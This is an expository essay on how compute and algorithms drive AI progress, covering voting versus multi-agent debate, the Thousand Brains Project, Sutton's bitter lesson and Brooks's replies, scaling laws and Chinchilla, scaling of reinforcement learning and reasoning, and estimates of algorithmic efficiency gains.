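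This adds up to about 68%, for five times the compute. Twenty-five attempts would raise it to about 85%. There is no gain if the attempts always make the same mistakes. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) points out that the same is true of attention heads, since two identical heads reduce random error no more than one does.

Random variation between attempts isn't enough to make them independent in the way this calculation requires. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over five attempts raises its accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, so its overall accuracy falls to 58%. Voting makes the model's most common answer to each question more likely to be chosen, so it helps only when that answer is right.

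Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong votes can be split among several answers. If a model is right only 30% of the time, the right answer still wins the vote as long as no single wrong answer is as common.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for models that write out their reasoning. Choosing the most frequent of 40 answers to each question improved the arithmetic of all four models in the study. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion links, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Returns diminish after about 40 answers, by which point the model's most common answer is more or less clear. The result therefore implies that PaLM's most common answer was wrong on about a quarter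 of the problems, and more votes could not correct those.

Voting uses more compute, but it can be a better use of that compute than letting one attempt run longer. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gave two small models more room to reason and found that their accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred tokens. Voting among several attempts could make use of a larger budget, and it raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 88.9% to 93.7% on GSM8K, though the gain on a harder set of questions was only 0.3 points. Newer models trained to reason at length can use much longer chains, but some companies still sell longer reasoning and voting together. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models*, Kimi K2 Thinking has a "heavy" mode that runs eight lines of reasoning and combines their results, using eight times the usual compute.

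### Does debate add anything to voting?

In a debate between models, each one answers the question, reads the others' answers and then revises its own. After a few rounds, a program usually takes a majority vote. Early studies found that debate beat a single answer, but three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so a fairer test compares the debate with a vote among nine independent answers from the models.

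*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. It compared nine forms of debate with a simple vote on the five initial answers, which takes less compute than any of the debates. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three models debating for three rounds with a vote on nine answers, so that both methods used the same number of answers. It tested 23 models, as well as 80 teams of three different models.

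| Test | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% (best form) |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% (best form) |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 80 mixed teams | – | 89.4% | 88.4% |

In the test of 23 models, debate also took 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because each model had to read what the others had written. *Think More or Read More?* gave debate and voting the same token budget instead of the same number of answers, and found them within 0.7 points of each other at all six budgets.

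Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of debate. In the model, a debater's confidence is based on a count of evidence. A debater with six units for the right answer and four for the wrong one is 60% confident in the right answer. It then reads five answers from debaters like itself. On average three are right and two are wrong, so the count becomes nine to six, still 60%. Individual debaters change their minds in both directions, but on average the group gets no closer to the truth.

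In the model, a debater counts answers without judging their quality. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, debate should help. Choi and colleagues estimated how much it could help by preventing any debater who had found the right answer from abandoning it. In five-round debates, average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much a debate could gain if debaters recognised a correct answer when they saw one.

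Debate apparently helps to some extent. Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters corrected more mistakes than they introduced. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange of answers, then stayed flat. But independent voting with the same number of answers worked equally well.

#### Exceptions and the value of diversity

The clearest exceptions involve new information. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine sets of questions with four models. None of the methods beat a single model reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations. But one of them, AgentVerse, scored 85.6% on a programming test, against 78.0% for a single answer from GPT-4o mini. AgentVerse had an extra stage that ran the programs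 and reported what happened, which gave the debaters evidence they could not have got from discussion alone.

Other exceptions are smaller. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average. Choi and colleagues found that debaters with assigned roles, such as a doctor and a psychologist, answered up to 84.2% of medical questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for a vote. But Ferreira and colleagues found that giving small models personalities usually lowered their accuracy. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by 7.3 points. More varied personalities did less harm but still didn't improve accuracy.

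Zhang and colleagues thought that the debaters needed to be different models, trained on different data. When each debater drew at random on GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the simplest debate method averaged 76.7%, up from 74.3% with GPT-4o mini alone and 69.9% with Llama alone. But GPT-4o mini averaged 77.0% in their own tests when it reasoned step by step and answered once, so the mixed debate needed several times as many answers to match the better model working by itself. In the 80 mixed teams studied by Ferreira and colleagues, accuracy likewise depended on how capable the members were and not on how much they differed.

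One model can also consider several approaches by itself. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), researchers told a single model to work carefully, try multiple approaches and verify the result. On one set of hard questions, a Qwen model got 66.7% right with 619 tokens, while a debate got 60.7% with 17,401. The same instruction lowered another model's score on difficult arithmetic from 24.7% to 18.7%. Still, the Qwen result suggests that a single line of reasoning may provide much of the benefit of debate with far fewer tokens.

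Most of these experiments used small models and short questions with one correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the best ones already get nearly everything right on such tests, which leaves little for debate to improve. The results provide little evidence about long projects in which agents investigate different things and each learns something the others do not know.

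### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project designs its system around many views instead of adding them to an existing network. It grew out of the work of Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of early handheld computers, who believes that the outer layer of the human brain consists of thousands of similar units that each learn their own models of objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a system called Monty, built from modules that imitate these units.

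Each module receives input from a small sensor patch and the patch's location. As the patch moves over a cup, the module records what it finds at each position and builds a map of the cup. To recognise an object later, it compares what it senses with its stored maps and rules out those that do not fit. The modules also vote on what the object is. One fingertip on a curved rim could be touching a cup or a bowl, but input from several fingertips in different places can be enough to identify the object immediately. Unlike repeated answers from one language model, these votes draw on different observations, so their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

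Monty needs little computation to learn because it changes only the map of the object in front of it, and only at the place it is sensing. A conventional neural network adjusts links that many objects share, so it needs many examples, and learning a new object can damage what it knew about the old ones. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty learned quickly and with little computation in tests on recognising household objects and their orientation. It also compared favourably with vision transformers, which apply attention to images, in the computation needed to recognise an object. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers let Monty see only one side of each object.

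Monty needs little computation to learn mainly because of how it stores what it learns, not because it has many modules. Voting reduces the number of movements Monty needs, but every module computes at every step. If five modules recognise an object in a fifth of the steps one module would need, the answer comes sooner, but the total computation is about the same.

Monty is also much narrower than the networks it competes with. Its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects with parts at fixed positions, and they supply the position of each sensor. This suits a robot handling a cup, which then doesn't have to learn such things from data. A language model has neither built in, which is one reason it needs so much more data, but it can also write a program or summarise a contract. *The Thousand Brains Project* calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation"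 and expects later systems to model things at "any level of abstraction". The 2025 tests covered only physical objects, which, unlike a contract, have surfaces that a sensor can move across.

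## What happened as computing power grew: the bitter lesson and scaling laws

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". He called the lesson bitter because these methods repeatedly outperformed ones that researchers had designed around their own understanding of a problem.

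Moravec had expected something similar in 1976, when he wrote that researchers with enough computing power could try inefficient methods and improve the ones that worked. Sutton had four more decades of results to draw on. Soon afterwards, other researchers began measuring how much a given increase in compute improves a language model.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton bases his conclusion on four observations about the history of the field:

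1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to put more computation to work.

His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as if the amount available to them were constant. If its price halves every two years, the same money buys less than three times as much computation after a three-year project, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to better results. After twenty years, it buys about a thousand times as much. A program could in principle use both human knowledge and more computation, but working on one takes time from the other,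 and hand-made knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some programs used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical programs that did much more calculation beat them. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, cylinders or other features that people had chosen, whereas modern networks learn their own. Moravec's Cart used the older kind of method, which lost to learned features, because it picked out distinctive points by a rule he had devised.

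Sutton therefore advises researchers to build only methods of discovery into AI systems, not what people have already discovered about space, objects or symmetry. Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's system, goes against this advice because it has built-in assumptions about objects.

An argument from history can have exceptions, such as the mutilated chessboard problem, which no likely increase in computer speed would have solved without the colour count. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the problems Sutton cites, and he doubts that anyone will find one for the mind, whose contents he calls "irredeemably complex".

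### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalls that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, because they had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, dates the turning point to the 1970s, when computers were fast enough for tree search to beat programs that imitated how people said they chose their moves.

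However, Deep Blue also contained a lot of human knowledge. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped IBM's team adjust the scores and prepare openings. The match therefore supports the claim that search is valuable more than the claim that built-in knowledge is useless. Experiments with modern chess programs on old computers separate the effects of hardware and software more clearly.

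More speed alone would not have made Deep Blue's method work for Go. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only about one and a quarter moves further ahead, or two and a half with alpha-beta pruning at its best. Programmers also had no good formula for scoring a Go position. AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built, dealt with both problems by learning:

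1. One network learned to predict strong players' moves from 30 million positions in human games.
2. The program improved that network by playing against itself.
3. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from any position.
4. During a game, the program searched mainly the moves that the first network rated highly, and used the second to help judge where they led.

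AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. The following year DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. After three days of self-play, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It ran on four specialised chips, while the older version had used 48.

This supports Sutton's third observation, since the program did better without human examples. But DeepMind had also redesigned the network. It found that using a newer type of layer and merging two networks into one each added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating, which measures playing strength from game results. A player rated 600 points higher should win about 97% of games. Search mattered even more, as AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 when it played without looking ahead.

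Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that AlphaGo was in some sense only a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, with an innovation in the search. TD-Gammon was a program from the early 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself. On that view, the basic method existed for more than twenty years before computers were fast enough to use it on Go. This is what we would expect if, as Moravec claimed, hardware sets the pace of AI.

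### Where the human ingenuity went

Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people were still contributing ingenuity to AI but had moved it into the design of networks, training data and chips.

His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It slides the same small detector across the whole picture. A detector covering 5 by 5 points has 25 adjustable numbers. Without this design, a picture of 256 by 256 points would need a separate detector at each of 65,536 places, or about 1.6 million numbers, and the network would have to learn what an edge looks like at every place. The designers supplied the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

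Google researchers tested a less extreme version of this in 2020 with the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge about images than convolutional networks do. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge therefore helped until there was enough data and computing power to replace it. This is close to Sutton's second and third observations, though Brooks is still right for anyone who has only a million images.

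Brooks also objected that people have to label the training images, which he considered another way of building in knowledge. Language models need little of this labeling, because the next word in a text serves as the label. People still had to write the text, although they did not write it to train a computer.

Kosko (2015), in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, argued that the real advance had come from processing power, not from any fundamentally new algorithm. He cited two popular methods, k-means clustering and backpropagation. K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items, dates from at least the 1960s. Backpropagation, which works out how each link in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, had appeared by the 1970s. Kosko bet that future thinking machines would also be old algorithms on faster computers.

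Brooks answered the same question for the website Edge that year. He agreed that deep learning was an update of backpropagation and needed massive computing power and new data sets, but said it also depended critically on new scientific ideas. Backpropagation was originally practical only for networks of two or three layers.

An experiment at Microsoft in 2015 supports Brooks. A network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. When the researchers added shortcuts that carried information past some of the layers, networks with more than a hundred layers trained well. A faster computer would have trained the 56-layer network sooner but would not have fixed it. Kosko's bet has half succeeded, since language models still learn by backpropagation, but they use the transformer, which appeared two years after he wrote.

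In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they improve with more computation. His remaining disagreement with Brooks is mostly about how to judge methods. Sutton compares them by how good they eventually become, while Brooks also wants to count all the money, electricity and human effort needed to get there.

### Do language models fit the lesson?

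Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models. Sutton is less sure that these models are an example of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would count as another instance of the lesson.

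Sutton has since called language models both a positive and a negative example. They improved enormously by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite and the world is much larger. Asked whether companies could get around this limit by generating artificial training data, he called the idea "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes like a bat. Someone would have to understand the problem to produce suitable data, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need that expert.

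The objection is reasonable for a new physical skill, but it doesn't hold for all artificial data. Moonshot's rewritten passages helped its model recall facts, even though they added none to the original text. The interviewer also pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to correct the simulation whenever it differs from real driving conditions.

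Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that it could be in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge and lose to methods that scale better. AlphaGo Zero fits that pattern, but recent language models fit it less well, because companies now train them on human text first and then improve them with reinforcement learning. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

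When Patel raised this result, Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. A program can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, much as it can with a chess move, but it has to learn what happens in the physical world. The distinction is real, but in drawing it Sutton concedes that a model that started with human text can then learn by trial and error where something can check its work.

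Sutton's other complaint is that language models stop learning once people start using them. Javed mentioned partial exceptions, such as a programming tool that collects data from many users and then updates its model. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that human-level AI may still be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. Sutton also treats the bitter lesson as an observation about one period of history, and told Patel that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

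### How loss falls as compute grows

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a given amount of compute improves transformers, which Sutton's essay does not quantify. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, most of which set the strength of its links. The team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of parameters lowered it by about 5% when data was ample.

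The network's shape mattered much less than its size. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. This is evidence that some design choices are unimportant, but they compared only transformers, so it does not show that using a transformer was unimportant.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 models:

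L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the reducible loss. A/N^a is the part due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the part due to limited training.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N per token.

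This is enough to calculate the best use of a compute budget C:

1. Choosing N also fixes D, because D = C/(6N).
2. A larger model reduces the size term but leaves compute for fewer tokens, which increases the data term. At the best balance, a small change in either direction no longer helps, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b.
3. The two terms therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, so N^a and D^b grow in proportion to each other.
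4. Since N times D is C/6, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)).
5. Putting these into the formula, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/C^(ab/(a+b)).

The published values of a and b were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They found that the software for the original fit had stopped too early. They also found that the reported error range was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify.

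Their fit gives a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, so ab/(a+b) is about 0.178. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about a third, to 10^−0.178, or 0.66, of its previous value. The original exponents give a cut of 30%, so the correction hardly changes this result. It changes the recommended balance much more, from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20.

### A better model from the same compute

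Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Companies largely followed this advice, training most of the biggest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the advice partly to a flaw in the experiments. During training, engineers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a network, and a model does best if this schedule ends when the training data run out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and used the loss partway through as the result for a shorter run. Shorter runs therefore looked worse than they would have with schedules that matched their length, which made extra data seem less useful.

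To test the new advice, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the company's earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The loss figures in the following table come from putting each model's size and data into the corrected formula. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
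| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reducible loss | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from a shortage of data, so training a smaller model for longer was a good tradeoff. According to the formula, a model with the right balance of size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the training compute. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher. In 2021, forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

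The researchers found a better way to use the compute they already had, without needing a new kind of network, so the discovery is an example of ingenuity substituting for computing power. But they made it by training hundreds of models, which takes a lot of compute.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

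### What scaling laws leave out

A scaling law describes one method with one kind of data, and a better method has a different curve. The formula also only approximates that curve. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the effects of model size and data interact. When fitted to the smaller models in one large set, it predicted the loss of the bigger ones with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's formula, though its advantage was slight for the furthest extrapolations.

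Extra compute improves a model much less if the amount of training data stays the same. According to the corrected formula, a model limited to Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla. That is about eight times Gopher's size and compute.

Returns diminish even when size and data grow together. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes about 2,400 times the original amount. The total loss falls by a smaller proportion, because E, the irreducible part, doesn't change. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect model would reach 16.2%.

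Small gains on each token compound over a long passage. The same tenfold increase would make a real passage of 100 tokens nearly 200 times as probable under the model. Errors compound too. A model that gets each step of a task right 90% of the time almost never completes 100 steps without a mistake, but at 99% per step it succeeds more than a third of the time. Smooth improvement in prediction can therefore make a model suddenly able to do new tasks.

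For the same reason, particular abilities are hard to infer from the loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss in 2023 from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and did better in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but it did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

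Scaling laws show that, for a given method and enough data, more compute reliably produces better predictions. This supports Moravec's view that compute matters, across a range of compute he could not have tested. Scaling laws don't show how much compute human-level AI requires, because nobody knows what level of prediction error corresponds to human-level ability.

### Compute for reinforcement learning

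Hoffmann's formula applies to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and a program or another model rewards the successful attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that improvement at this stage follows an S-shaped curve: the success rate rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off towards a ceiling. The researchers measured this by regularly testing each model on 1,000 problems it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each.

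The formula for the success rate R is:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the starting rate, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k the steepness of the curve. The study found that some training methods have higher ceilings than others, while many details of a method affect only how quickly a model approaches its ceiling. A company that chose a method by its early results could therefore end up with one that has a lower ceiling.

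A ceiling on the gains from more compute is hard to detect in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this is because most training runs stop long before the curve flattens. It compared the S-curve with a straight line in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points, and both fitted the results almost perfectly. Their forecasts for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in programming and planning.

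An invented example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and k is 1:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 56% | 60% |
| 27 | 59% | 70% |

A company that had measured only the first three rows could not tell which curve its results followed, because the forecasts for the next doubling of compute would differ by only about two points. These experiments therefore show that performance keeps improving for a while, but not how much it will eventually improve. Some levelling off is also unavoidable, because no model can solve more than 100% of a set of problems. A harder set would have a different curve.

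### Compute for longer reasoning

When companies trained language models to reason at length before answering, using more compute to run a model became a second way to improve it. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so writing out intermediate results lets it do more calculation on problems that take many steps, and lets it detect and correct mistakes.

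OpenAI introduced this approach in its o1 model in September 2024. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, its previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74%. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more reasoning time per problem. On its graphs, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor.

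The Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a similar method in January 2025. It rewarded its model R1-Zero mainly for correct final answers and gave it no worked solutions from people to imitate. During training, the model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had programmed it to reason for longer. This method fits Sutton's lesson better than pretraining does, but R1-Zero began as a language model already trained on human text.

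A model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations for each token it generates. A 500-token answer takes about 70 trillion operations, equivalent to less than a second of a human brain's work by Moravec's 1998 estimate. Reasoning for 20,000 tokens takes 40 times as many operations, or about 28 seconds of brain time.

Simply making a model write more has limited value. In a 2025 experiment called s1, researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish its reasoning. The model's score on the same exam rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off. The much larger gains of o1 and R1-Zero came from training that taught the models to use the extra tokens well.

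Compute used to train a program and compute used to run it can partly replace each other. Andy Jones found in 2021 that a program for the board game Hex, if trained with ten times the compute, could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute during the game. When a system has many users, it makes sense to shift more compute to training, which the company pays for only once. For a single very important question, it can be cheaper to run an existing model for longer.

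### Is scaling running out?

Brooks raised the problem of cost in 2019, noting that some computer architects thought the doubling time of a single chip's computing power was lengthening from one year to twenty. He also thought only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of the time. Since then, companies have bought many more chips and designed some specifically for neural networks. Based on estimates for GPT-3 and Grok 4, the training compute of the largest models grew about 1,700-fold between 2020 and 2025.

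This shows that compute kept growing despite slower progress in individual chips, but it doesn't fully answer Brooks. The corrected formula implies that putting all the extra compute into pretraining would have removed about 73% of the reducible loss. Removing 73% of what was left would take another 1,700-fold increase. Sutton's original explanation relied on computation becoming cheaper by itself. If companies have to pay for most of the increase, they can run out of money while more compute would still improve their models.

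Another weakness of reinforcement learning is sparse feedback. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may have to write 10,000 tokens to get one reward for success or failure, which provides at most one bit of information. Patel described the philosopher Toby Ord's related suggestion that such sparse information might restrict reinforcement learning to one skill at a time. Sutton replied that the approach is fully general, since different games are only different situations within one world. Results such as R1-Zero's show that sparse rewards can be enough when a model has already learned a lot in pretraining. They are weaker evidence that sparse rewards would be enough for tasks that take months, where each attempt is expensive and success is hard to measure.

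The most influential recent argument is that training data is limited. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was still growing while there was only one internet. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on about 216 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that companies would run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

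The limit is real but not sharp. Training that 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 26 times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training it on new text. Pretraining has also kept improving since Sutskever spoke. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before.

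## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

A model's loss can fall because its developers used more compute or used it more efficiently. To separate the two, researchers fix a level of performance and measure how much compute each year's methods need to reach it. If a method from 2020 needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some score and a method from 2024 needs 50, training has become twenty times as efficient, regardless of any change in chip prices.

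Moravec claimed that hardware determines how fast AI advances, and he tracked the price and speed of computers. If much of AI's progress came from better algorithms, he was tracking only one of its causes.

### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains efficiency gains with a graph of capability against training compute. For any one method, capability rises with compute. An improvement such as better filtering of training text shifts the curve to the left, so a model reaches the same capability with less compute.

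Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. A company that uses 100 units of compute, with methods five times as efficient as those of the reference year, has 500 units of effective compute. The following calculation divides the growth between the two:

1. Going by the figures for GPT-3 and Grok 4, the training compute of the largest models grew about 4.4-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. Rounded to fourfold, that is two doublings a year.
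2. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months. Efficiency then doubles one and a half times a year, which makes it 2.8 times as high.
3. Effective compute grows by 4 × 2.8, or about elevenfold a year, which is three and a half doublings.
4. Algorithms supply 1.5 of the 3.5 doublings, or 43%.

Counting doublings is the same as using a logarithmic scale, which makes sense here because the two factors multiply.

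At these rates, a forecaster who counted only hardware would miss almost half the growth and predict progress too late. A thousandfold increase takes five years from hardware alone and less than three from hardware and algorithms together. Moravec's dates for human equivalence contain only part of this error, because his estimate of the brain's computing power already assumed very efficient programs.

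### Image recognition and language models

In an influential early study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured in 2020 how much training compute newer neural networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, cheaper chips alone would have cut the cost about elevenfold.

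On those figures, algorithms contributed more than falling hardware prices did, but companies were also spending far more on compute. Hernandez and Brown combined a 25-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2018 with a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used in the largest training runs, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Algorithms supplied only about a fifth of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Their share of the progress therefore depends on whether one compares algorithmic gains with growth in the compute a dollar buys, which Moravec projected, or with growth in the compute companies used.

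The rate also differed between tasks. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer outperformed a translation network from three years earlier while using 61 times less compute, an improvement of nearly fourfold a year. The rate for image recognition was about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models are harder to compare, because few people train an old design at a modern scale. Anson Ho and colleagues dealt with this in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting one formula to data on the performance, date and training compute of 231 models. They added the year of publication to a scaling law, so that each passing year had the same effect as enlarging a model and its training data by a constant factor. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

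If physical compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for 30% of the combined growth with a halving time of 14 months, and 55% with a halving time of 5 months. The formula assumes that efficiency improves smoothly, so it can't show whether progress came steadily or in a few jumps such as the transformer.

Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms overall. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* reports that the relative importance of algorithms fell over time. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, thought algorithms had probably kept improving at a constant rate while companies increased compute faster. For example, OpenAI's training compute grew more than a hundredfold in the 16 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, algorithms would have become four times as efficient in that time, accounting for less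 than a quarter of the combined growth, measured in doublings.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a more direct test because a modern program can run on an old machine. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would play at about Kasparov's level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. Good software could therefore have matched the world champion on a desktop computer three years before Deep Blue, a supercomputer, did.

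A 486 of that type ran at roughly 70 MIPS. Moravec rated Deep Blue's chips as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 40,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's improvement, because the chips were built for chess. Still, it supports McCarthy, who expected a better understanding of chess to produce strong programs that did far less calculation. Stockfish achieved this differently than he imagined. It still searches a great many positions, but it discards unpromising moves much more aggressively than Deep Blue did.

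Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, used Hippke's results to compare software with hardware in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2021 essay. He took as his baseline Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. A team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute if it had modern software, or for far less than a thousandth of the spending on compute if it had modern hardware. Software therefore accounts for at most 36% of the improvement. Christiano chose a version of Stockfish without neural networks to exclude the compute used to train them.

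He got the opposite answer when he asked how to reach the playing strength of 2015. Software then looked far more important, because old programs, in his words, "just can't scale" to modern performance. The relative importance of software and hardware therefore depends on the playing strength chosen, even when the programs and machines compared are the same.

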